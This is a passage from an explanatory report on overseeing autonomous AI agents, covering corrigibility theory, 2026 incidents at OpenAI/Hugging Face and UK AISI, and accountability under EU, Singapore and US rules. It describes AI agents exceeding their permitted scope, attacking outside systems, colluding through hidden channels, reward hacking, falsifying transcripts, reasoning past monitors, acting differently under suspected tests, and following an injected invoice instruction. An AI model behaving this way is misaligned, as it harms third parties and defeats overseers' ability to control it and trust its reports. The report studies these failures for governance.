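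The company also has to hold anything that depends on the blocked step, such as an email telling the supplier that the money is on its way. Some of these connections are easy to miss, such as when two unrelated purchases draw on the same budget. The payment service should check a held payment again before releasing it, because a buyer may have paid the invoice in the meantime.

A selective hold makes sense only if the problem is limited to that step. If the strange bank details came from a supplier's typing error, the rest of the agent's work is probably fine. But if they came from an attacker who can change the agent's memory, every payment is suspect, and the company should freeze them all until it knows more.

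### Work that has already moved on

Stopping an agent doesn't stop the work it has passed to others. Suppose a company's agent orders 100 tonnes of steel instead of 10. By the time one of the company's buyers freezes the agent, the supplier's agent may have bought the raw material and a haulier's agent may have booked the lorries. The company can revoke its own agent's credentials, but this has no effect on the other two agents.

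Undoing the order can be difficult even within the company. If a second agent has rented storage for 100 tonnes, correcting the order to 10 tonnes still leaves the company paying for space it doesn't need. The *Five-Plane* architecture treats this as a hard problem because reversing one agent's work may require changing the work of every agent that has since acted on it.

Good records at least help people find the harm. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If somebody learns that the agent saved false bank details at 10 a.m., the company can list the payments and messages that relied on them without reviewing the whole day's work.

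Before placing its first order with another organisation, the company needs an agreement on who there can accept a cancellation, how quickly they will respond, and when it becomes too late to cancel, such as when a supplier starts cutting the steel. The company can test the agreement by cancelling a small order. If the supplier takes four hours to respond but starts cutting after two, the company should treat orders to that supplier as irreversible and have a buyer approve the large ones.

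## Will an optimising agent accept correction?

An emergency stop on a factory press works the same way whatever the press is making, but an optimising agent's score depends on whether people stop it. The agent may therefore treat correction as an obstacle to its goal. It may also score well on its measure while defeating the measure's purpose. Neither behaviour requires malice or consciousness. A chess program protects its queen because positions with a queen tend to win, and an agent that scores well by saving money could protect its access to the bank account for a similar reason.

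### When the measure replaces the purpose

Suppose the purchasing company measures savings as the discount from a supplier's list price. One supplier lists steel at €1,000 a tonne and sells it for €950. Another raises its list price to €1,300 and sells at €975. By this measure, the agent saves 5 percent with the first supplier and 25 percent with the second, so it buys the more expensive steel.

A more capable agent can make this worse. If one supplier in 100 inflates its list price, the chance of finding one rises from about 5 percent when an agent compares 5 quotes to about 99 percent when it compares 500. After an upgrade, the company's measured savings might rise along with its steel bill. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. *Delegation Without Living Governance* calls the danger over-obedience, because the agent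 does exactly what the company asked for. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, learned an unintended goal from a reward that seemed to fit the intended one.

AI researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns its reward in a way nobody intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI also reviewed the training of a recent research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and that the training had then reinforced the searching.

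The company could score the agent on the total cost of steel that arrives and passes inspection. That score would be much harder to inflate, but any measure leaves something out, so people will need to correct the agent later.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, presents a simple model of when an agent gains by letting a person switch it off. The agent moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The agent is trying to achieve what the person values, but isn't certain what that is.

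Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent acts at once, it can expect

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

A perfect judge would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

The agent gains 4 by deferring because the judge knows something it doesn't. Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

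$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 + 0.4e \times (-10) = 6 - 10e$$

This is more than 2 only when $e$ is below 0.4. More generally, if the agent thinks the action is good with probability $p$, deferring beats acting only when $e < 1-p$, meaning that the judge is wrong less often than the agent expects to be. An agent that is 99 percent sure gains by deferring only if the judge errs less than 1 percent of the time. An agent that is certain of the action's value gains nothing from deferring to a perfect judge and expects to lose by deferring to a judge who sometimes errs.

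The value of deferring also depends on which mistakes the judge makes. If she approves a share $m$ of bad actions and refuses a share $f$ of good ones, deferring is worth $6(1-f) - 4m$. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86 percent of dangerous commands, but with $m = 0.86$ the agent still gains by deferring as long as the judge refuses fewer than about 9 percent of good actions. Even if she approves everything, the agent loses nothing by deferring. It has reason to avoid her when she refuses good actions or takes too long. If waiting for her decision lowers the agent's payoff by 3 points, deferring to a judge who errs 10 percent of the time is worth 2, the same as acting at once.

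*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that an agent with too much uncertainty will defer so often that it is hardly useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates a preference, and the agent estimates from it what the person values. If the person is imperfectly rational, the agent will leave the off-switch working only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty still isn't sufficient. In the example with $e$ at 0.5, deferring is worth 1, so an agent that is only 60 percent sure would still act at once.

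### Agents that know more, or think they do

The original game assumes that the person can judge the action at least as well as the agent can. Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and found that an agent helping a perfectly rational person may still do best by sometimes avoiding shutdown.

Suppose 30 percent of unusual steel orders are worth +10 and the rest −10, and only the purchasing agent can tell them apart. If it sends the buyer every order, she sensibly refuses them all, and the result is 0. If it places the good orders itself and drops the others, the average result is 3. If it sends her only the good orders and she approves them all, the average is also 3, but her approval adds nothing because she is relying entirely on the agent's selection.

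Bypassing the buyer is good for the company only if the agent knows which orders are good. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that errors in how programmers specify an agent's possible goals can remove its incentive to follow a shutdown command. In the numerical example, suppose the agent puts the chance that its action is good at 99 percent when it is really 60 percent, and the buyer errs 5 percent of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.5. The agent is therefore most likely to ignore correction when it is confidently wrong and the company most needs it to defer.

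### Learning from interruptions

An agent may also learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. If sorting earns 6 points and fetching earns 10, but rain interrupts half the trips and they earn nothing, fetching averages only 5 points. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, although nobody wanted to discourage it from fetching.

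Orseau and Armstrong propose that the agent learn as though the interruptions won't happen. Q-learning, a standard method, already does this. It rates a choice by the best action that could follow, rather than the one that did, so a forced shutdown doesn't lower its rating of going outside. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually followed, so it needs a small change. Under certain conditions, the agent's behaviour eventually approaches what it would have learned without interruptions. The proof covers only the long run, so it doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave while it is still learning, and the remedy doesn't fix a badly chosen goal.

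### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or steering them. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted an agent that tolerates shutdown and changes to its goal, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, and keeps its safety mechanisms working or at least reports when they break. They also wanted any agents it builds or modifies to have the same properties.

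Even the shutdown requirement is hard to specify with a score. Suppose an agent expects 10 points from continuing its work and 0 from stopping. It has a reason to give up as many as 10 points to disable the stop button. If its designers award it 15 points for being stopped, it has a reason to cause a false alarm so that someone stops it. If they award exactly 10, it is indifferent between continuing and stopping, so it has no reason to repair a broken button or to avoid breaking it by accident. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

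The philosopher Elliott Thornley generalised the difficulty in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). His theorems show that agents satisfying a few innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something else they value to do so. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up to influence the button.

Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. It would prefer saving €50,000 to saving €40,000 if both runs last a month, but it would have no preference between a run that lasts a month and one that ends tomorrow. Such an agent has no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave roughly this way in small grid worlds, which are far simpler than the environment of a purchasing agent that reads email. Like indifference, the proposal also doesn't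 explain why the agent would keep the shutdown button working.

### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the automated scorer worked.

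OpenAI reports that most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly thought the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack couldn't have raised their scores. An agent can therefore do serious harm while pursuing a measure that exists only in its own reasoning. OpenAI also found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. It describes these as difficult tasks without a safe exit, since the agents rarely gave up.

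People at OpenAI saw parts of this weeks earlier. An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced a 27 June alert to agents, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI's repairs after the outage happened to erase the agents' messages, but the agents soon set up a new channel.

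A security alert about unusual use of credentials exposed the conduct on 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluation. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion three days earlier. Activity on the attack had fallen sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR doesn't know why those runs ended, so the end of the attack isn't evidence that anyone's supervision worked.

The other incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. During a hacking exercise on a simulated network, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

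AISI says the attempt caused no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute's security team discovered the conduct after noticing unusual data transfers out of its research systems.

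In both cases, the evidence that exposed the agents came from the systems they used, not from their own accounts of their work, which could have misled a reviewer. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The figure is uncertain because METR's investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

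### Which assumptions fail for language models?

The off-switch game treats an agent as having one set of beliefs that determines what it does. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 doesn't fit this description well. They replayed AISI's incident in simulation and added facts to the model's summary of its earlier work. These facts suggested or stated that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more facts they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But even with 16 additions, it kept attacking in every run.

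A section that told the model outright not to attack worked much better, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent. People would normally put such an order in the agent's instructions rather than in a summary of its past work, and the model might obey it more reliably there. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they acknowledged the harm. So the purchasing company would learn little by asking its agent whether it would accept being switched off.

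Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as evidence that the project's maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They attribute this bias to a drive to complete tasks, but they had little information about the model's training. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept such excuses, so they think Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company.

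Other assumptions also fail. In the game, the agent gains only what the person gains, whereas developers often train language models partly on automated scores. If a stopped run scores nothing, training may teach a model to avoid stops. Leaving stopped runs out of the training data wouldn't fully solve this, because runs in which the agent evaded a stop would remain. Developers also commonly train language models with methods that the proof about Q-learning doesn't cover.

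The simplest versions of the theory have one agent and one switch, but agents can also work in groups. METR found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and switching off one of them would have left its messages for the others to use. Thornley's theorems concern agents with fairly orderly preferences. A language model may not have such preferences, so the theorems don't show that it will resist shutdown. But an agent without them could be harder to predict, and an agent that contradicts itself can still be very persistent.

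### Do newer models accept limits better?

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each with a hacking task and a tempting target outside its scope.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason the model gave when it didn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
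| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less. OpenAI's later models attacked more, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that Astra attacked more often than its predecessors. GPT-5.5's perfect record is less reassuring than it looks, because its stated reasons for not attacking were mainly practical barriers, and it might attack once it can overcome them.

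The newer Anthropic models also mentioned much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. Suppose two models would each attack 20 percent of the time when they don't suspect a test, and never when they do. If one suspects a test in 2 percent of test runs and the other in 95 percent, their measured attack rates will be 19.6 percent and 1 percent. The second will look about twenty times safer, but the two will be equally dangerous in real work that neither mistakes for a test.

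The newer models may really have improved, since a well-trained model should refuse actions that are out of scope. But they may just be better at recognising tests, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. AISI had the same difficulty with a separate result, in which neither of two Claude models spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research.

Awareness can also bias a test the other way, because a model that believes its environment is simulated may attack more freely than it would in real work. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its 32 percent attack rate could be too high. The attacks still broke the limits of its task. Mythos 5 also said its target was simulated when it was attacking a real person, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation isn't a good reason to dismiss its behaviour.

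### Training or outside limits?

Some researchers think layers of authority above an agent will work only if its developers have trained it to accept them. The OpenAI incident supports this view. OpenAI had placed limits around its agents, but hundreds of persistent agents that shared what they learned got past those limits. An agent that looks for a way around every refusal treats each rule its overseers write as another problem to solve. Chin and colleagues add that disruption is enough to make people lose control, even if no AI gains it. The agents at OpenAI often got in one another's way and gained nothing on their scores, but they still caused an outage and broke into another company's systems.

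Others argue that outside limits must hold whatever the agent wants. AISI (2026), for example, says test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The evidence on newer models supports this view, because nobody can yet tell how much of their good conduct depends on the models suspecting they are being tested. AISI's incident shows less about how well limits work, because the institute had deliberately switched some of them off.

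The two views are compatible because training affects how often an agent tries to get past a limit, and the limit affects how often it succeeds. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an agent that tries once a month has about a 1 percent chance of getting through in a year, and one that tries 100 times a day has a 50 percent chance within a week. The real risk is higher, because an agent can learn from its failures and pass on what it learned.

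So training makes limits last longer, but it isn't safe to rely on training to prevent the worst outcomes, partly because a limit is easier to test than training. The company can send 300 forbidden payments to its payment service and count how many get through, and the service won't behave differently during a test.

The purchasing company can't retrain the model it buys, but it can avoid giving the agent reasons to resist correction. It can exclude days on which a buyer stopped the agent from the savings score. It can also accept "no supplier meets these terms" as a finished task, so that the agent has a safe way to end an impossible order. The agent shouldn't be able to change its own credentials, its logs or the program that stops it. If the company's alarm for repeated blocks shows that the agent tried to make the same forbidden payment by five different routes, a buyer should freeze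 the account, even though all five attempts failed.

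## Who answers for the system when several organisations and countries are involved?

If an autonomous purchasing agent pays a thief instead of a supplier, the supplier can't sue the agent. A person or an organisation has to answer for the payment, and there are usually several candidates.

Suppose a false invoice for €40,000 contains a hidden instruction for an AI agent to use new bank details. An outside service that converts invoices to plain text passes the instruction on, and the agent's model follows it. The vendor that built the agent shipped it with a setting that lets it update bank details without confirmation. The purchasing company left the setting on, and a buyer approves the payment. The conversion service, the model's developer, the vendor, the purchasing company and the buyer could each have prevented the loss, so each can truthfully say that somebody else could have too.

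| Who | What they control | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, and what the model tends to refuse | The tools and permissions that customers give it |
| Agent vendor | The harness, default settings and updates | The customer's suppliers and internal rules |
| Tool supplier | One service, such as reading invoices | What the agent does with the result |
| Company running the agent | Permissions, budgets and staff | How the model works, and what an update changed |
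| User | Instructions and approvals | What the agent did between approvals |
| People affected | Almost nothing | Often, that an agent was involved at all |

*Regulating AI Agents* describes a "many-hands problem", in which nobody has a complete view of the risk or full responsibility for it. The EU's AI Act deals with this by giving separate duties to the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent built on somebody else's model therefore involves two regulated objects, the model and the system, and that two companies may have to answer for them.

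Tool suppliers mostly fall outside these roles, so their responsibility depends on contracts. If the invoice service charges €50 a month and its terms limit its liability to a year's fees, the purchasing company can recover at most €600 of its €40,000 loss.

The people affected have the weakest position. The Act lets them complain to a national authority but gives them no right to sue. For that they have to rely on other laws, which may work well for some of them. The unpaid supplier has a contract with the purchasing company and can usually demand its money, whoever caused the mistake. But a firm that the agent wrongly reported to other buyers as fraudulent may have no contract with anyone in the chain.

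### When is it fair to blame the overseer?

The buyer is the easiest person to blame because her name is on the approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the system and the companies behind it.

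Blaming the buyer is fair only if she had the authority, the evidence and the time to prevent the loss. She had the authority if she could refuse or freeze the payment without first persuading a manager. She had the evidence if her screen showed that the bank details had changed that morning. She didn't have the time if the money left two minutes after the alert and she needed six minutes to respond.

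An ordinary log often can't settle these questions. Janssen points out that a record of an action, its time and its permission doesn't show whether a human could have intervened. To show that, the log must also record who had the authority to override the agent at that moment and how long they had to do so. To show that the agent's authority was valid, the log must record who granted it, what it covered, and that nobody had revoked it before the payment. Making the log tamper-proof doesn't help if it never contained these facts. Janssen has planned an experiment to test whether expert panels need the extra information, but has not reported results.

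The people who wrote the agent's rules are in a different position from the buyer. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people who set an agent's rules in advance must answer for what it does, even if they are not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Under this view, which they call "strict moral answerability", the finance director must explain and respond to the €40,000 supplier payment, even if her rules were reasonable when she wrote them.

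This seems right as long as answering for a loss doesn't automatically mean being punished for it, and the person who answers had a real opportunity to take precautions. If the vendor loosened a default rule overnight without telling its customers, the finance director had little chance to guard against the change.

Baum and colleagues also distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, for which different people are responsible. In the purchasing company, each could occur through no fault of the buyer. The director might have forgotten to mention bank details (specification), or the vendor's software might have weakened her rule (translation). The agent might have broken a clear rule (compliance), or an auditor might have skimmed the records of an earlier theft (inspection).

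### Why separate governance teams struggle

The purchasing company might try to solve the problem by making one department responsible for governing its agents. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) looked at how German public bodies do this for digital projects generally. They interviewed one official from each of six agencies, three federal, two state and one municipal.

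The agencies had separate units or individuals for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, often with the power to veto a project. Project teams consulted them at specific points, such as when a project started or began using a new kind of data. The officials generally didn't treat governance as continuing work after a project was approved. Several described the relationship between project teams and compliance staff as adversarial, and some said that teams cut back their plans before the compliance staff saw them. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

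Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents would strain this arrangement by producing far more events that need attention. A conventional project might consult the data protection unit five times a year. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and one in 200 requires consulting the unit, there would be ten consultations a day, or about 2,500 in a working year. Agents also work across departments. One that answers citizens' questions may require the IT department, the customer service staff and whoever controls the data to work together.

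One proposal is for governance that is centrally coordinated but distributed. The departments that use an agent would oversee it day to day, because they understand the work, while central specialists would handle tasks such as testing before launch and occasional audits. Each group would have its own tools, so that a benefits officer sees the agent's decisions in the terms of her own job instead of a technical log. Officials who had worked in mixed teams, with compliance staff involved in running the project, reported more success.

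Six interviews are too few to provide the strong evidence that Schmitz and colleagues say they found for their view. All six officials had taken a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, and they mostly described ordinary digital projects, so the conclusions about agents are largely inferences. The proposal also adds work for departmental staff, who the officials said often had a very heavy workload already. If a department makes its officers oversee an agent without reducing their other work, it creates more crumple zones.

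### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 is the Act's main rule on human oversight, and it applies to high-risk systems. The purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants is. The table explains each clause using the example of a recruiter who oversees such an agent.

| Clause | What it requires | For an agent that screens applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | The recruiter can follow the screening, not only read the final shortlist |
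| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | Somebody may well paste an applicant's health details into the agent |
| 14(3) | Oversight fits the risk, the autonomy and the context. The provider builds measures in, specifies measures for the deployer, or does both | The vendor adds a stop button and tells the recruiter to read every tenth rejection |
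| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and notice anomalies | She knows that it misreads career breaks |
| 14(4)(b) | They can remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she will tend to accept its ranking |
| 14(4)(c) | They can interpret its output correctly | She knows what a score of 70 means |
| 14(4)(d) | They can decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can put a rejected applicant back on the list |
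| 14(4)(e) | They can intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Stopping it also holds any rejection emails it hasn't sent |
| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and borders | Doesn't apply |

The Act requires providers to enable the abilities in the fourth paragraph only "as appropriate and proportionate", so they have some room to decide how much is enough. *Regulating AI Agents* criticises the paragraph for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, and that somebody can stop it or reverse its actions. Clause (b) is also weak on its own, since static warnings did little to help people notice compromised agents in Li and colleagues' experiment.

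Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to suspend it if it presents a serious risk. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, which Article 13 requires to describe the oversight measures. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that nothing clearly requires deployers to carry out the measures a provider has specified, but a regulator could reasonably treat skipping them as a breach of the duty to follow instructions.

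The Act therefore covers two of the overseer's three needs fairly directly. Article 26 requires that she have authority, and Article 14 requires evidence that she can understand. Neither specifies how much time she must have. A recruiter with 400 rankings to check in an afternoon has about 36 seconds for each. She could argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" at that pace, but her argument would depend on that one word.

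None of this applies yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. The Council approved the amendment on 29 June 2026, and it became law in July. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the screening agent, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Many older papers give the earlier date of August 2026.

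### Is an agent for many purposes high-risk?

The Act classifies a system largely by its intended use, which is difficult when the same agent can screen job applicants and buy steel. A vendor might hope to avoid the high-risk rules by writing "not for hiring" in its terms of service.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would make that difficult. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including the instructions and contracts. If the provider's brochure shows the agent ranking applicants, a disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough to avoid that classification.

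Suppose the vendor consistently excludes hiring from the agent's intended uses, but the purchasing company uses it to screen warehouse staff anyway. The company has changed the agent's intended purpose, so it legally becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original vendor would normally have to help by supplying technical documents, information about known weaknesses and access for testing. But the amended Act removes this duty if the vendor clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. Excluding hiring can therefore both keep the vendor outside the high-risk rules and free it from having to help the company.

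This is fair to a vendor that gave a clear warning, and it should discourage companies from ignoring one. It helps the applicants much less, since they may depend on a company that has a provider's duties but knows little about how the agent works.

Classification will remain uncertain for many uses. A 2023 study of 106 AI uses, done before the Act's wording was final, found no clear classification for nearly 40 percent. But other laws still apply to an agent outside the high-risk category. Nannini and colleagues say the rules depend on where the agent works, what it does to outside systems and whose rights it affects. For example, data protection law covers an accounting agent that handles suppliers' personal data.

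### Singapore's guidance and the US accord

Singapore chose to advise companies instead. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's January announcement of the framework, says that humans are "ultimately accountable". The regulator published an expanded version of the framework in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the update distinguishes the role of companies that provide a platform for agents from that of companies that build systems on it.

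IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) holds the deployer accountable for its agents even when other companies supplied the parts. It advises deployers to settle security, performance and data protection in their contracts. If a vendor can't provide basics such as a log of the agent's tool calls, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent less to do. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person or department that answers for it, and users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. If the people who approve an agent's actions can't be reached, the default should be to refuse the action.

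One of its case studies shows how a company could record delegated authority in the way Janssen recommends. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the director of human resources issues a digital credential that states which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks any that it doesn't allow and records the attempt. This is the company's own description, and it doesn't include test results.

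IMDA also recommends auditing the human reviewers, for example by tracking how often they reject an action and how quickly they decide. A low rejection rate is weak evidence of carelessness, as it is with Claude Code's permission prompts. If a buyer decides in five seconds because 300 requests are waiting, the company should shorten the queue before it criticises her.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December, the companies and the government's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the deadlines for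 control standards and board reviews fall in January.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Singapore's framework | US accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Providers and deployers | Organisations that deploy agents | Six AI companies |
| What it asks for | Article 14 and related duties | Limits, approval points, clear contracts, audits of reviewers | Safety teams, outside auditors, control standards, board reviews |
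| When | December 2027 and August 2028 | Now | From 31 December 2026 |
| Penalty for ignoring it | Fines, or removal from the market | None | None |

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that deployers can choose whether to follow Singapore's framework, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions. A court could perhaps use the framework to judge what a careful company would have done, which would give the framework some indirect force.

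The US accord is harder to enforce. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, reports that it creates no legally binding rules, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that there is no penalty for missing the deadlines. The companies also have to hire their auditors before the control standards are due, so the auditors may start work without an agreed standard. Only six companies signed, so the accord doesn't cover the many others that build or run agents. Still, public deadlines make it easy to see who has missed one, and most people benefit more from a safety team that exists in January than from a legal duty that starts in December 2027.

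### What can outside assessors see and publish?

Anthropic and OpenAI had already given some outsiders access before the December deadlines. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

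OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

The limits on publishing seem reasonable if the companies use them sparingly, since a report could reveal a security weakness. The agreed scope may matter more, because an assessor who reviews a finished model but not the company's internal tests could do excellent work and still miss an incident like the one in July, which began in an internal test.

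Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison describes their access better than their power. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, while METR is a nonprofit that can only report what it finds. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, METR provides oversight without control, so someone else has to act on what it publishes.

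### California's suit against OpenAI

A court can force a company to act, but usually only after the harm is done. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The case has barely begun, but the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

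Foreseeability is hard to judge for agents, because companies use them partly to find solutions that nobody thought of. OpenAI could argue that nobody predicted this particular attack. The state could reply that a company can expect that agents under pressure to solve a task will look for ways around its limits, even if it can't predict the exact attack. The earlier signs inside OpenAI could support the state's argument, although the people who saw them may not have understood them.

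This case has an unusually short chain of responsibility. OpenAI trained the models, built the test and ran the agents, and the victim was another company with its own lawyers. If the purchasing company's agent had broken into a supplier's systems, a court would first have to decide whether to look at the model's developer, the vendor or the purchasing company.

### When the parts are in different countries

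Suppose the purchasing company is in Lyon and its new market is Brazil. The company rents the agent from a vendor in Texas, which stores the logs with a cloud company in Singapore. After a faulty update on a Saturday evening, the agent sends 30 Brazilian suppliers notice that their contracts are over, and several of them lay off staff.

The evidence, the power to stop the agent and the liability are now in different places. The company in Lyon can revoke the agent's access to email, but only the vendor can withdraw the update, which may be causing the same trouble for other customers. The logs are stored in Singapore in the vendor's account. The suppliers might win a case against the company in a Brazilian court, but they may need help from courts in other countries to obtain the logs or collect the money.

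Delay can also destroy the evidence. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, so the logs may no longer exist if a request for evidence takes eight months to pass through two countries' courts. The rule doesn't apply to systems that aren't high-risk.

The Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU and systems whose output people use there, so the Texas vendor may have duties under it. It also covers affected people, but only those in the EU, so the Brazilian suppliers gain little from it.

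Enforcement is divided even within the EU. National authorities generally handle high-risk systems, while the Commission's AI Office handles general-purpose models and systems built by the same company as their underlying model. If the agent's vendor uses another company's model, an investigation may involve both a national authority and the AI Office. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, and only some of them work on enforcement.

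When agents deal directly with each other, it can also be hard to check who authorised an action. IMDA notes that today's systems for checking identity mostly assume one person with fixed permissions, and work poorly when an agent acts for several people or creates further agents. A Brazilian supplier's agent might receive a cancellation from a helper that the purchasing agent had just created, and have no reliable way to check whether anyone in Lyon authorised the cancellation.

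### One accountable operator, or shared duties?

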